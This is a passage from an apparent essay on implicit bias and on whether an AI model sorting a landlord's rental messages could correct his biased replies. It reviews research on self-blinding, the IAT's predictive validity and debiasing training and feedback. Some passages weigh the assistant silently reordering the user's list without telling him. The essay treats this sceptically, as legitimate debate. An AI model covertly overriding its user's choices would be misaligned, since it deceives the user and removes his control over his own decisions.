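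The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's criticism of his defence of purification. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attacked. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification can do without an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how an ideal reasoner would proceed. This suits the case of the man whose replies do not fit his belief about names. It does not remove Savage's difficulty, since the man could restore the fit by changing either his replies or his belief.

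### Hard cases

A woman asks an AI assistant to pick out messages worth answering on a dating app, and it finds that she rarely replies to men of one ethnicity. She is dismayed and wishes she were different. But she doesn't want to sit through dinners with men she isn't attracted to, and she thinks doing so would be unkind to them. In Frankfurt's terms, she would like to have other desires but does not want to act as though she had them. She therefore endorses acting on the preference, although she regrets having it. An ideal adviser might disagree with her, knowing that she would come to like several of these men within an hour. It also matters when the preference operates. If she skips messages because of the sender's name, before she has looked at a photo, she isn't yet acting on attraction, and she may well reject that habit.

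Another woman uses an assistant for walking directions, and it learns that at night she avoids streets where men are standing around. At breakfast she calls this silly. If her unhurried judgement determines what she endorses, she rejects the fear. But at breakfast she is safe and may find it hard to imagine how the street feels at midnight. An adviser who knew that the street was safe might still recommend the longer route, because ten minutes of dread is unpleasant even if nothing happens. And if Black men frighten her more than white men do, she might stand by her caution while rejecting that difference. An assistant that asked her only whether she endorsed "the fear" would miss that distinction.

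Suppose the landlord defends the pattern because he wants a flatmate who shares his first language, and still defends it a week after reading the figures. He endorses the pattern by Frankfurt's test and by the test of unhurried choice. A better-informed adviser might point out that most of the applicants with foreign names speak the language fluently, so names are a poor guide to whether someone shares it. The assistant can tell him this and offer to sort by language. If he answers that he would still rather not live with people who have foreign names, he endorses the bias, and any argument for changing his list has to come from the law or from fairness to the applicants. Dismissing his defence as a further symptom of bias would be a mistake, because then no answer he gave could count against the premise that he does not endorse it.

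A different landlord says that applicants' names do not matter, but only because that is what decent people say, and he is privately relieved by who ends up in the flat. He does not hold the rule he states. Silent correction would give him applicants he doesn't want and no credit for being fair, so his values would be an odd justification for it. But it is easy to see insincerity where there is none, because someone who means what he says and falls short of it can leave exactly the same record of replies as someone who never meant it.

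### What people choose when they can guard against bias

If people reject their biases, we would expect them to avoid those biases when doing so is easy. Sean Fath, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll have studied one easy way to do this, self-blinding, in which people choose not to see information that could bias their judgement.

In *Exploring Preferences for 'Blinding' One's Own Judgment*, Fath (2020) reports a study in which 803 people with managerial experience rated an applicant for a social media job. Half chose whether the application summary would include a name and photo, and 37.6 percent of them said yes. The others first answered whether they should see these details to make an unbiased judgement. Only 15.1 percent thought they should, but 21.5 percent then chose to see them, so at least 6 in every 100 people in this group must have asked for the details just after saying that they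 should not see them. In six replications, between 37 and 49 percent of people wanted the name and photo when they simply chose, and between 19 and 27 percent did when they first considered what they should do.

Asking what people should do "to be unbiased" shows what they think fairness requires, but not whether they want to be fair. An earlier experiment at Duke University left those words out. Its 273 student participants graded someone's answers to a creativity task, believing that the grade would affect a cash prize. Of those who answered whether they should see the person's profile, only 18.4 percent said yes, while 46 percent of those who simply chose wanted to see it. The gap between what people think they should do and what they choose therefore does not depend on those words, although in that study thinking about the question first did not significantly change what people chose.

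Much of the gap seems to come from curiosity. Fath found that it shrank when people knew they could look later. In a study with 1,199 participants, 43.6 percent wanted to see an applicant's name and photo before rating the application if that was their only chance. When they could also choose to rate the application first and look afterwards, 21.3 percent wanted to look straight away. *Blinding curiosity* (Fath, Larrick and Soll, 2022) reaches the same conclusion from seven studies, and *Self-blinding and the benefits of willful ignorance* (Fath, Zhang and Larrick, 2025) adds that people have mistaken beliefs about how useful the information is. Neither motive amounts to endorsing a bias. For example, a landlord may want to know who is writing to him without wanting the name to affect his decision.

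The research blog Data Colada offers a less charitable explanation, that people often deliberately use information they "should" ignore and can often ignore it when they want to. Fath tested this by showing a photo to all 203 participants in a hiring task, including those who had declined to see it. Some saw a younger man and others an older one with the same résumé. On a seven-point scale, people who had declined the photo rated the older man about a point lower (3.77 against 4.79), as did those who had asked for it (3.97 against 4.95). This suggests the photo influenced people who did not want it to. But nobody told them to disregard it after they saw it, and the thin résumé may have seemed less believable for an older applicant. Fath found the age bias again with fuller applications, though that study did not show the photo to people who had declined it.

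The design of the form also affects what people choose to see. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023), in *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, gave 798 people with hiring experience a checklist of facts about applicants. Participants ticked either the items they wanted to see or the items they wanted to leave out, and they chose either for themselves or for a colleague. The list included the applicant's name and picture for half of the participants, and race and gender for the rest. The table shows the average percentage who chose to see these items.

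| How people chose | Name and picture | Race and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Ticking what to see | 31.3 | 12.8 |
| Ticking what to leave out | 43.4 | 21.1 |
| For themselves | 44.1 | 21.3 |
| For someone else | 30.2 | 12.9 |

A name often reveals gender and ethnicity, yet people were much more willing to see names and pictures than to see race and gender. Many may not have recognised that a name could bias them. People were also stricter with others than with themselves, as one would expect if they thought bias was mainly other people's problem. Changing what a tick meant moved the figure for names and pictures by 12 percentage points. So the choice to guard against a bias depends on context, as the price of a mug does. The man's leaving a box marked "hide names" unticked is therefore poor evidence that he endorses his bias, and if he ticks it, the layout may be part of the reason.

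### Evidence that a person rejects a tendency

The assistant might find a rule the man has stated, such as a line in his advertisement saying that everyone is welcome. This is useful evidence because he wrote it before anyone confronted him with his replies. But it may be for show, or he may never have thought about what it covers. A specific rule that he has kept at some cost is better evidence. If he once kept the room empty for two weeks to give late applicants a fair hearing, he probably means it.

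The assistant could also check whether he chooses differently when he deliberates. If the gap between local and foreign names disappears among the messages he took time over, that would suggest he does not accept the tendency when he is paying attention. However, he may take time only over applicants he already likes, and an even reply rate among those would be weak evidence about the rest. He might also deliberately choose to hide the names, but that choice may depend on how a form is laid out. A trial with the names hidden would be more informative, provided he has to decide again whether to continue, since he might otherwise leave the setting on out of inertia.

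The most direct evidence is how he reacts when the assistant shows him the pattern, because his reaction concerns this tendency rather than fairness in general. But it is easy to misread, since he may be surprised without objecting, apologise out of embarrassment, or be defensive at first and change his mind later. His reaction will also depend on whether he reads about two reply rates or about five people he would otherwise have answered. It would help to ask again a week later, and to ask what he wants the assistant to do rather than how he feels about the figures. The assistant can get this evidence only by telling him about the bias. If it corrects his list without telling him, it has to rely on what he has said in general terms and how he has behaved.

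## How well implicit measures predict what a person does

If the man letting the room had once taken an IAT on native and foreign names, the assistant might treat his score as evidence about his replies. The strength of that evidence depends on the test's predictive validity, which is how well its scores predict behaviour. Psychologists have argued about this for well over a decade. Their estimates have tended to fall, and much of the remaining argument is about how much a small correlation matters.

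### Two averages from overlapping studies

In a 2009 meta-analysis of 184 separate samples with 14,900 participants, Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation of .274 between scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) and behaviour. The behaviour ranged from racial discrimination to consumer choices, drinking and close relationships. Questionnaires predicted behaviour better on average, but their results varied much more, and they did worse on topics where people worry about the impression they make. In the 32 samples about behaviour between Black and white people, the IAT predicted better than questionnaires, with a correlation of .236 against .117. This suggested that the test could detect discrimination that people would not or could not report.

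*Predicting ethnic and racial discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell, Blanton and colleagues, 2013) covered only race and ethnicity, and found an average correlation of .148 for tests about Black and white people. The two teams drew on many of the same studies but counted different results from them. Greenwald's team counted correlations that theory or the original researchers had predicted, while Oswald's team counted any correlation with an outcome that arguably measured discrimination, including policy preferences, response times and brain activity. The Oswald data included 33 correlations between a race IAT and how participants judged or treated a white person, and these averaged about zero.

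Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, removed the results that the 2009 rules would have excluded, and the average correlation for race tests rose to .204. They considered both sets of rules justifiable. The narrower rules suit someone who wants to know whether the test works where it should in theory. But a researcher who finds no correlation can easily conclude that he never expected one, and there was little theoretical reason to expect no correlation with behaviour towards white people, since a race IAT score depends as much on reactions to white faces as to Black ones. The broader rules also better fit the situation of someone who has a score and wants to predict behaviour that nobody has studied.

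Oswald and colleagues found that the correlation was .22 when researchers compared how a person treated Black and white people, and .15 when they looked only at behaviour towards Black people. The man's bias is a difference between two reply rates, so the higher figure is more relevant to him.

### Small correlations and large consequences

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued that even a correlation of .148 is enough to matter to society, because small effects add up when they apply to many people or repeatedly to the same person. As an example, they used figures on police stops from New York City and imagined that every officer had taken a race IAT. If scores correlated with racial profiling at .148, the gap between Black and white stops would be smaller by 9,976 stops a year, or 5.7 percent of all stops, if all officers scored one standard deviation below the mean than if they all scored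 one standard deviation above it.

Small effects can add up when they are repeated. Suppose that members of a majority clear each of a series of hurdles with probability .99 and members of a minority with probability .98. The probability of clearing 25 hurdles in a row is the probability of clearing one raised to the 25th power, so 78 percent of the majority and 60 percent of the minority remain, although the correlation between group and outcome at any one hurdle is only .041.

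The man's applicants are in a similar position. If equal numbers of people with local and foreign names write to him, and he replies to half of the first group and a third of the second, the correlation between name and reply is only about .17. Yet someone with a foreign name who writes to five landlords like him has a 13 percent chance of hearing from none of them, compared with 3 percent for someone with a local name.

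But .17 is the correlation between an applicant's name and the outcome, while .148 is the correlation between a judge's test score and how much that judge discriminates. If every landlord discriminated equally, whatever his score, names would matter a great deal but the test would predict nothing. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek compare the two kinds of correlation when they discuss the four-fifths rule, under which American courts may suspect illegal discrimination if one group succeeds less than 80 percent as often as another. They calculate that, for two groups of equal size, this threshold corresponds to a correlation of .111 if half of all people succeed, and only .037 if a tenth do. They also cite two Swedish hiring experiments in which Arab-Muslim applicants succeeded 67 and 59 percent as often as others, with correlations of .113 and .181. All of these correlations measure how much the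 applicant's group matters, so they show that a small correlation can mean serious discrimination, but not that a small correlation with a test score is useful.

The police example uses the right kind of correlation, but it assumes that lowering officers' scores would reduce stops. The correlation might instead arise because officers with high scores work in different precincts. The philosopher Timothy Fuller, in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, argues that these correlations matter for both individuals and groups, but accepts that they do not establish causation. Oswald and colleagues, in their reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015), maintained that all the meta-analyses show that IAT scores predict discrimination poorly, and that the societal significance of the small effects is unknown. That seems the fairer description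 of what the correlations alone can establish.

### Why the estimates vary so much

Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, combined 217 research reports with 36,071 participants, several times as many as either earlier review of discrimination. The correlation between IAT scores and behaviour depended strikingly on method. It averaged .37 in studies that set out to test the link, used the standard IAT with clearly opposite attributes, compared behaviour towards two groups, and matched the content of the test closely to the behaviour. In studies that did poorly on these points, it averaged .02. Neither average is precise, because the higher one is based on only 13 results and the lower one on 6.

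Kurdi and colleagues found that the IAT predicted controllable and uncontrollable behaviour about equally well, although in theory a test of automatic reactions should be best at predicting behaviour that people do not control. This suggests that the test would predict the behaviour of a landlord who answers messages at leisure about as well as that of one who makes snap decisions.

They also found that most of the studies had far too few participants, with an average of 166 per report. In a study of that size, a correlation must be roughly .15 or more to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is .10, the study has about a one in four chance of getting such a result. When journals prefer significant results, the published average will therefore be too high. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack suggests on his blog, Replication Index, that this publication bias may also be partly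 why results vary so much. Small samples make null results hard to interpret too. PsyPost's *common test of implicit racial bias fails to predict prosocial behavior* describes an experiment in which 456 people could share money with someone of another race, and their IAT scores did not predict how much they gave. Even a study of that size would miss a true correlation of .10 about four times in ten.

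*Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) cites a range from Kurdi's meta-analysis, −.14 to .32, within which 90 percent of correlations between IAT scores and behaviour should fall. Because the range includes negative values, someone using the test in a new setting can't be sure that higher scores will go with more discrimination rather than less. The paper offers several explanations for the weak results. People who are good at switching between tasks get lower scores, whatever they think of the groups, because the harder pairing slows them down less. The IAT also measures liking, whereas behaviour often depends on what someone wants. The man may like people from another country but not want to share a kitchen with someone whose habits he can't guess. And the test measures a general reaction to a group, while he is deciding about one applicant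 for a room.

*A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures of Bias and Prejudice* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) avoided small samples by using volunteers on the Project Implicit website. It analysed 206,290 sessions from 120,882 people. Each session covered one of ten topics, such as race, age or weight, and included a short questionnaire about attitudes, one implicit measure and 25 further questions that served as outcomes. The IAT's average correlation with the resulting 250 outcomes was .079. The average was .12 for race, .21 for sexuality and .01 for the stereotype that science is male.

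These outcomes were answers to questions about policies, beliefs, past contact and how people expected to react, not observed behaviour. That may put a test of automatic reactions at a disadvantage. But Axt, Buttrick and Feng had replaced 17 questions from an earlier version because those questions did not reliably correlate with an IAT, which would tend to raise the average.

A variant called the single-category IAT did better, at .098. It shows only one group, for instance only Black faces, along with good and bad words. The two tests also gave different results for the same population. On the standard race IAT, participants on average favoured white people over Black people (a mean D score of 0.35), but on the single-category version they associated Black people slightly more with good words than with bad ones. Both results could be accurate, since someone can like two groups and like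 one of them more. But whether a person is judged "biased" can depend a lot on which test he took.

### A study that both sides designed

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes and discriminatory outcomes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) is an adversarial collaboration, a study run jointly by researchers who disagree. It had 2,114 white American participants. Its 13 authors included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had written the critical 2013 meta-analysis with Oswald.

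The study used four implicit measures of racial attitudes. Two were the standard IAT and the single-category version. In the evaluative priming task, a face appears just before a word, and the computer records how quickly the participant classifies the word as good or bad. In the affect misattribution procedure, a face appears before an unfamiliar symbol, and the participant judges how pleasant the symbol is. The study also used four questionnaires about racial attitudes and four laboratory tasks that measured discrimination. The tasks included the ultimatum game, in which participants divide money, and the trust game, in which they decide how much money to give a partner who may return none of it.

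The researchers used structural equation models, which estimate what several measures of the same thing have in common, called a factor, and then relate the factors to one another. This reduces the effect of random error in any single measure. They repeated the analysis under many reasonable choices of method. The implicit measures explained about 2.5 percent of the variance in discrimination beyond what the questionnaires explained, which was about 45 percent.

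The 45 percent figure refers to what the four tasks had in common, which nobody observes directly and each task measured poorly, so it does not show that a questionnaire could identify people who discriminate. The correlations with single tasks were much lower. *Willful Incompetence* (2025), another post on Replication Index, lists them for the race IAT as .03, .14, .05 and .11, so even the highest explains only 2 percent of the variance in how people behaved on that task. Noise in the tasks is partly responsible, because no measure can predict erratic behaviour well, but that does not help someone who has to predict one decision.

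There was some evidence that the implicit measures predicted behaviour better for people less able to control their attention and impulses, and for people less motivated to control prejudice. If the man sincerely wants to treat applicants equally, his score may be even less informative than the average suggests. The collaborators could not agree on whether their results were encouraging overall, but they agreed that researchers should next study organisations that, unlike laboratory games, hold people accountable for their decisions.

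The result for questionnaires is the opposite of what Greenwald and colleagues found for race in 2009. It also differs from Kurdi's meta-analysis, in which implicit measures had a slightly larger unique effect than explicit ones (.14 against .11). But a much larger review is consistent with the 2026 study. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (Phipps, Hagger and Hamilton, 2025, *Psychological Bulletin*) combined 1,108 studies of many kinds of behaviour. Both kinds of attitude had small unique effects, and the effect of explicit attitudes was larger. How much conscious control people had over the behaviour, and whether they had reason to worry about looking bad, made little systematic difference. A lot of variation remained unexplained.

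So the assistant would probably learn more by asking the man detailed questions about his attitudes than by giving him an IAT. But his remark that names do not matter is a poor substitute for a questionnaire, and he has more reason than a study participant to describe himself favorably, because he is talking to software that will remember his answers.

### One attitude or two

Incremental validity is how much a measure adds to a prediction once other measures are known. The 2.5 percent is an estimate of it, and other studies have found similarly small increments. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, for example, reports that two IATs had an average standardised effect of .12 beyond two questionnaires. One possible explanation is that the test detects a second, hidden attitude that questionnaires miss, which would support the first premise, that people have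 biases they do not notice.

A second measure can improve a prediction even if it measures the same thing as the first. When two people guess a suitcase's weight, they make different errors, so the average of their guesses is usually better than either guess alone. Questionnaires and IATs could likewise be two imperfect measures of one racial attitude. The correlation between them is low, averaging .24 across the 126 studies that Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues (2005) combined, but this does not rule out a single attitude, because errors in either measure would lower the correlation.

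Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, simulates 1,000 people, each with a single attitude that influences their behaviour. An explicit measure reflects this attitude fairly well and an implicit one less well, and neither is related to behaviour except through the attitude. Yet when Feraco uses both measures together to predict behaviour, each is statistically significant, with coefficients of .19 and .10. A careless researcher would report that explicit and implicit attitudes have separate effects on behaviour.

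This problem affects the 2026 study less than it would an ordinary regression, because the study's models allow for random error in each measure. But the models can't remove anything besides the attitude that the implicit measures share, such as quickness at sorting. Schimmack makes this criticism in Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* The evaluative priming task and the affect misattribution procedure contributed little to the implicit factor (loadings of about .08 and .25, where 1 would be a perfect measure), so the factor consisted mostly of what the two IATs had in common. Because the two IATs are nearly the same task, people could score similarly on both for reasons other than the attitude, but the published model assumed they did not.

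When Schimmack dropped that assumption, a model with a single attitude factor for all 12 measures fitted the data very well, provided that three pairs of similar measures, including the two IATs, could share something beyond that factor. He also points out that the race IAT predicted the four tasks no better than the affect misattribution procedure did, which is odd if the IAT measures the attitude much better. In another model, which treated those two measures as equally valid, the correlation between the implicit and explicit factors rose from .41 to .74. Even then, the data were not consistent with a perfect correlation, so the two factors may still differ somewhat.

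Feraco reanalysed the same data by adding a general attitude that underlies both the implicit and explicit factors. In this model, the effect on discrimination was .60 for the explicit factor, about .15 for the general attitude and .09 for the implicit factor. The implicit factor's effect was no longer statistically significant. Feraco concludes that its apparent contribution to prediction beyond the explicit factor disappears.

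As printed, however, the model has too many unknowns for these estimates to mean anything. With the usual convention for setting the scale of each factor, it has eight: one link between the general attitude and the explicit factor, the variance of the general attitude, the unexplained variances of the other three factors, and three effects on discrimination. The data supply only six numbers about the implicit, explicit and discrimination factors, three variances and three covariances. The model is therefore not identified, which means that even unlimited data could not determine its values.

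To see how this affects the conclusion, suppose the general attitude correlates .64 with both the implicit and the explicit factor, which gives the .41 correlation between the two factors. The table shows three sets of effects on discrimination.

| General attitude | Implicit factor | Explicit factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .16 | .67 |
| .15 | .09 | .60 |
| .35 | 0 | .51 |

The middle row contains Feraco's estimates. The top row has no general effect, and its implicit effect of .16 is the one Schimmack reports from the published model. All three rows imply practically the same correlations with discrimination: about .43 for the implicit factor and between .73 and .74 for the explicit factor. The good fit Feraco reports is therefore no reason to prefer the middle row. An extra restriction could make the model solvable, but the estimates would then depend on which restriction was chosen.

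The failure of this reanalysis does not show that a separate implicit attitude exists. The same correlations fit a simpler model in which a single attitude correlates .49 with the implicit factor, .83 with the explicit factor and .88 with discrimination, and nothing else has any effect. The simulation's general lesson therefore still holds. The data are compatible with either a small separate effect of implicit attitudes or none, and an increment of 2.5 percent is weak evidence that anyone has a bias a questionnaire could not reveal.

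A second measure of the same attitude is still useful for prediction, so prediction alone doesn't require knowing which model is right. An assistant would need to know which one is right before telling the man he had a hidden bias.

### What a score says about one person

Suppose the man's score is in the upper half of all landlords' scores. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the probability that he is also in the upper half for discrimination is

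1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

We can use geometry to calculate what share of landlords with above-average scores also discriminate more than average. If we plot each landlord's score against all the other influences on his behaviour, on scales that make every direction from the centre equally likely, landlords with above-average scores fill half the plot, or 180 degrees. Those who also discriminate more than average fill a wedge of 90 degrees plus the angle whose sine is r, the correlation between score and discrimination. For r = .274 that angle is about 16 degrees, so the share is 106 / 180, or 59 percent. For r = .10 it is 53 percent. The table applies this formula to the main estimates for the IAT.

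| Estimate | r | Variance explained | Upper half on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurdi and colleagues, weakest methods | .02 | under 0.1% | 51% |
| Axt, Buttrick and Feng | .079 | 0.6% | 53% |
| Oswald and colleagues, Black–white | .148 | 2.2% | 55% |
| Greenwald and colleagues, Black–white | .236 | 5.6% | 58% |
| Greenwald and colleagues, all topics | .274 | 7.5% | 59% |
| Kurdi and colleagues, strongest methods | .37 | 13.7% | 62% |

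Other writers give higher percentages for the same correlation because they make different assumptions. For r = .30, the formula gives 60 percent. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek give 62.3 percent, which is right if the outcome is yes or no and the score is continuous. Schimmack's 65 percent would be right if both were yes or no.

An extreme score is only a little more informative. A landlord picked at random has a 10 percent chance of being among the tenth who discriminate most. For a landlord at the 90th percentile on the test, the chance is about 13 percent if the correlation is .148 and about 17 percent if it is .274. An assistant that assumed every landlord with such a score was in that tenth would be wrong about more than four out of five of them.

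A correlation shows how people rank against one another, but not where on the scale fair treatment begins. If few landlords favour local names, many of those in the upper half for discrimination treat everyone alike. If nearly all do, so do most of those in the lower half.

The score is unstable. With a retest correlation of .50, the average that Greenwald and colleagues reported, one in three people who score in the upper half on Monday will score in the lower half on Friday. Axt, Buttrick and Feng found a correlation of only .35 among volunteers who happened to take the same test twice, which raises that share to nearly two in five. The man could take the test many times and average the results, but this would help only a little. If one sitting has a retest correlation of .50 and correlates .148 with behaviour, a perfectly stable score would correlate .148 / √.50, or about .21, with behaviour.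 He would then have a 57 percent chance of being in the upper half for discrimination, up from 55 percent.

Defenders and critics of the IAT largely agree that it should not be used to judge individuals. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek warn that using the test to pick out people likely to discriminate risks a high rate of errors. Ratliff and Smith, who both worked for Project Implicit, write that it should not be used for diagnosis or for selecting people, though they approve of using it to teach jurors about bias. Replication Index quotes their advice and asks why Project Implicit's website still gives each visitor a personal result. An assistant that rearranged the man's messages because of his score would go beyond giving him feedback by acting on the diagnosis.

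### How a measure can describe groups but not their members

Random errors cancel when researchers average many people's scores. Suppose landlords in one city score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than landlords in another. With 1,000 landlords from each city, that difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if only one landlord from each city takes the test, the one from the higher-scoring city will get the higher score only about 56 percent of the time. A housing charity could reasonably use the averages to decide where to look for discrimination, but it would learn almost nothing from them about any particular landlord.

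Average scores can also predict outcomes for reasons that don't apply to individual scores. *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* (Morehouse and Banaji, 2024) reports a robust association between regional averages on the race IAT and socially significant outcomes. *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2021) describes an interpretation in which a person's score reflects his social setting more than a lasting attitude. Someone who lives in a segregated city sees certain groups in certain roles every day, and these associations would be on his mind when he takes the test. His neighbours see the same things, so their scores would be similar. The city's average could then be a good sign of how unequal the city is, even though differences between neighbours would mostly be noise.

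If that is right, a high average in the man's city would be a reason to check his replies, but not to assume that he is biased and correct his list. The assistant can check them without any test, because his inbox contains the behaviour that the IAT is meant to predict. If he had answered local and foreign names equally often over several years, a high score would be a poor reason to change how the assistant sorts his messages.

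## Whether training or feedback changes biased decisions

Instead of adjusting the man's list, the assistant could try to help him become less biased. If it succeeded, he would answer applicants evenly without any correction. Psychologists and economists have tested many debiasing methods, which target an association in the person's mind, the person's awareness of a bias, or the decision itself.

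If the association changed, foreign names would no longer make the man letting the room wary. If his awareness changed, he would know that he answers half of one group and a third of the other. If his decisions changed, he would answer both groups at the same rate. One of these can change without the others. He could learn the figures, be sorry about them and go on replying as before. Or he could adopt a rule of answering everyone who can move in on the right date, and reply evenly while still feeling wary. A study that measures only one of the three is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

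### Changing associations

A common theory is that biased behaviour will change once the automatic association behind it does. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants to see how well this works. Some procedures trained people to link a group with different qualities. Others gave people the goal of being unbiased, threatened them, or put them in a particular mood. The paper used network meta-analysis, which includes indirect comparisons. If one study compares an exercise with doing nothing, and another compares a pep talk with doing nothing, the difference between their results estimates how the exercise would compare with the pep talk.

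Compared with a neutral task, procedures that directly weakened associations lowered scores on implicit measures by an average of .23 standard deviations, and giving people a goal of reducing bias lowered them by .29. At .29, a random person who has done the exercise scores lower than a random person who hasn't about 58 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The procedures that weakened associations changed behaviour by only .10 standard deviations, or 53 percent on the same comparison, and the other procedures meant to reduce bias had no detectable effect on behaviour.

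Forscher and colleagues also tested whether changes in scores explained any change in behaviour. In the 63 samples with the necessary data, they multiplied a procedure's effect on scores by the remaining relationship between scores and behaviour. The product, which is the part of the effect on behaviour that runs through the scores, was indistinguishable from zero for every kind of procedure.

The change in behaviour would have been tiny even if the theory were right. In these studies, scores and behaviour correlated at only .09 on average. If that whole correlation were causal, lowering scores by .23 standard deviations would change behaviour by .09 × .23, or about .02 standard deviations. An unreliable test understates both the change in the association and its correlation with behaviour, so for a test with a reliability of .50 the estimate should be doubled, to about .04. Getting more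 replies for applicants with foreign names would therefore require another method.

More than four in five samples in the meta-analysis consisted entirely of university students, and only 17 of 598 samples had a procedure lasting more than one session. There were also signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished, in which case the true effects on scores are even smaller than reported.

Calvin Lai, one of the two lead authors, gives four possible explanations in Washington University in St. Louis' *Change the bias, change the behavior?* for why changes in test scores weren't linked to changes in behaviour. The procedures may have changed the scores without changing the association, which Lai compares to moving the mercury in a thermometer without heating the room. Something unrelated may have interfered after the test. The tests may have measured attitudes to a whole group when the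 behaviour concerned one member of it. Or implicit bias may not affect behaviour at all, which Lai doubts because decades of other experiments show people evaluating things without intending to. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Under three of them, a better procedure might still work, but none is a reason for the assistant to offer the man association exercises now.

### Training

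Besides exercising associations, most training programmes teach people about bias, and some also teach strategies for resisting it. Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2021), in *Prejudice Reduction*, reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019, excluding those on prejudice against women. They found that 76 percent tested a "light touch" method, one that is brief, cheap and easy to carry out. About a third of the research was on second-hand or imagined contact, such as picturing a conversation with someone from another group.

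Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests publication bias. The large, careful field experiments that the review highlights often found limited effects. Few experiments tested the training that organisations ask for, such as courses for managers, health workers or the police.

Paluck and colleagues also describe a growing number of field experiments in which people's behaviour towards another group changed but their attitudes did not. They wonder whether the behaviour would eventually revert. If the change lasts, it is evidence that people can treat others better without first feeling differently about them.

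At least eight American states require implicit bias training as part of doctors' continuing education, but little is known about its effects. *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers* (Hagiwara, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 77 studies of such training. Only five measured whether providers behaved differently afterwards, and none measured what happened to patients. Only seven assigned people to training at random, and three of those found a significant change in attitudes or behaviour. Two-thirds of the studies didn't specify whether the training addressed prejudice (dislike of a group) or stereotypes (beliefs about it). The distinction matters because earlier reviews linked doctors' implicit prejudice to how well they communicate with patients but found little evidence that it affects the treatment they recommend. Training that reduced prejudice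 might therefore improve communication without changing treatment.

These figures are a reason to doubt confident claims that the training works, but they don't show that it fails, since hardly anyone has checked. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (Yang, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that did check, in which employees at a large company took an IAT about gender, learned their results and attended a course on managing stereotypes. Afterwards their attitudes were more favourable and they were more aware of the need to support women, but they chose women as mentors and as top employees no more often than before.

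Yang and colleagues explain this with a theory by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke. To correct a bias, people must know they have it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their response. The company's course helped people recognize their bias and want to correct it, but gave them little idea of how much to adjust. Suppose the man takes a course on housing discrimination and resolves to be fair. He still doesn't know that he answers 10 of every 30 applicants with foreign names and would have to answer 15 to match his reply rate for other applicants. He might correct too little by answering two more, or too much by answering all 30.

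Training can easily make people see bias more often without making them more accurate. In another study that Yang and colleagues summarise, a video course made people better at recognising sexist judgements but also more likely to object to judgements that weren't sexist, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

Defenders of training can point out that most of these programmes did not follow the theory of habits. According to Hagiwara and colleagues, people need to learn specific strategies that replace the old behaviour and then practise them repeatedly. More than half of the health-care courses took place on a single day. "Habit-breaking" programmes follow the theory more closely, and at least one seems to have changed decisions. In a 2017 study cited by Alesina and colleagues, Patricia Devine and others reported that such a programme increased the hiring of women in university departments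 of science and medicine. Most studies of training don't measure outcomes like hiring, so this result deserves more weight than another change in test scores. But a landlord who lets a room every year or two has few chances to practise, and may lose a new habit before he next needs it.

### Telling teachers their scores

Feedback is simpler than training because it only tells people something about themselves and lets them decide how to respond. Alesina and colleagues' experiments with Italian teachers are the best evidence that feedback can change decisions.

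Before the experiments, teachers gave immigrant pupils lower grades than native pupils with the same results on anonymously marked national tests. The gap was 0.10 to 0.14 points on a scale from 3 to 10, depending on how it was calculated. That alone does not prove bias, because teachers also see how pupils speak and behave in class. But among the strongest pupils, the gap was wider when the teacher's IAT showed a stronger stereotype.

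The first experiment involved 533 teachers of mathematics and literature in 65 schools. The researchers offered to email teachers their results on two IATs, and more than 80 percent accepted. The emails reached half of the schools just before teachers set their January grades, and the rest within two weeks afterwards. The teachers didn't know that the researchers would see the grades, so they had little reason to grade differently to impress them.

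Early feedback reduced the grade gap between native and immigrant pupils by 0.35 points, with immigrants' grades rising by 0.20 and natives' falling by 0.15. Immigrant pupils also became about 6 percentage points less likely to fail. Teachers normally set the January grade by averaging earlier marks and can round the result up or down, so a teacher who felt uneasy about the email could easily adjust grades right away.

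The effect was larger than the gap teachers had shown before. The comparison is not exact, because the earlier gap comes from June grades and teachers fail far more pupils in January. But when Alesina and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect was still about 0.23 points. Some teachers may have overcompensated. The researchers warn that teachers whose stereotypes had never affected their grading might respond to the feedback by favouring immigrants. The feedback was also not very precise. Each teacher took one test with male names and one with female names, and the two scores correlated at only .28, so teachers could have changed their grades because of a result that a second test would not have confirmed.

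Teachers who said that immigrants and natives should have equal access to jobs responded more strongly to feedback. We would expect this if feedback works by showing people a conflict with a rule they already hold. Feedback may therefore be more likely to change the decisions of a landlord who sincerely believes that names don't matter than those of a landlord who has no such rule.

### Personal feedback or a general message

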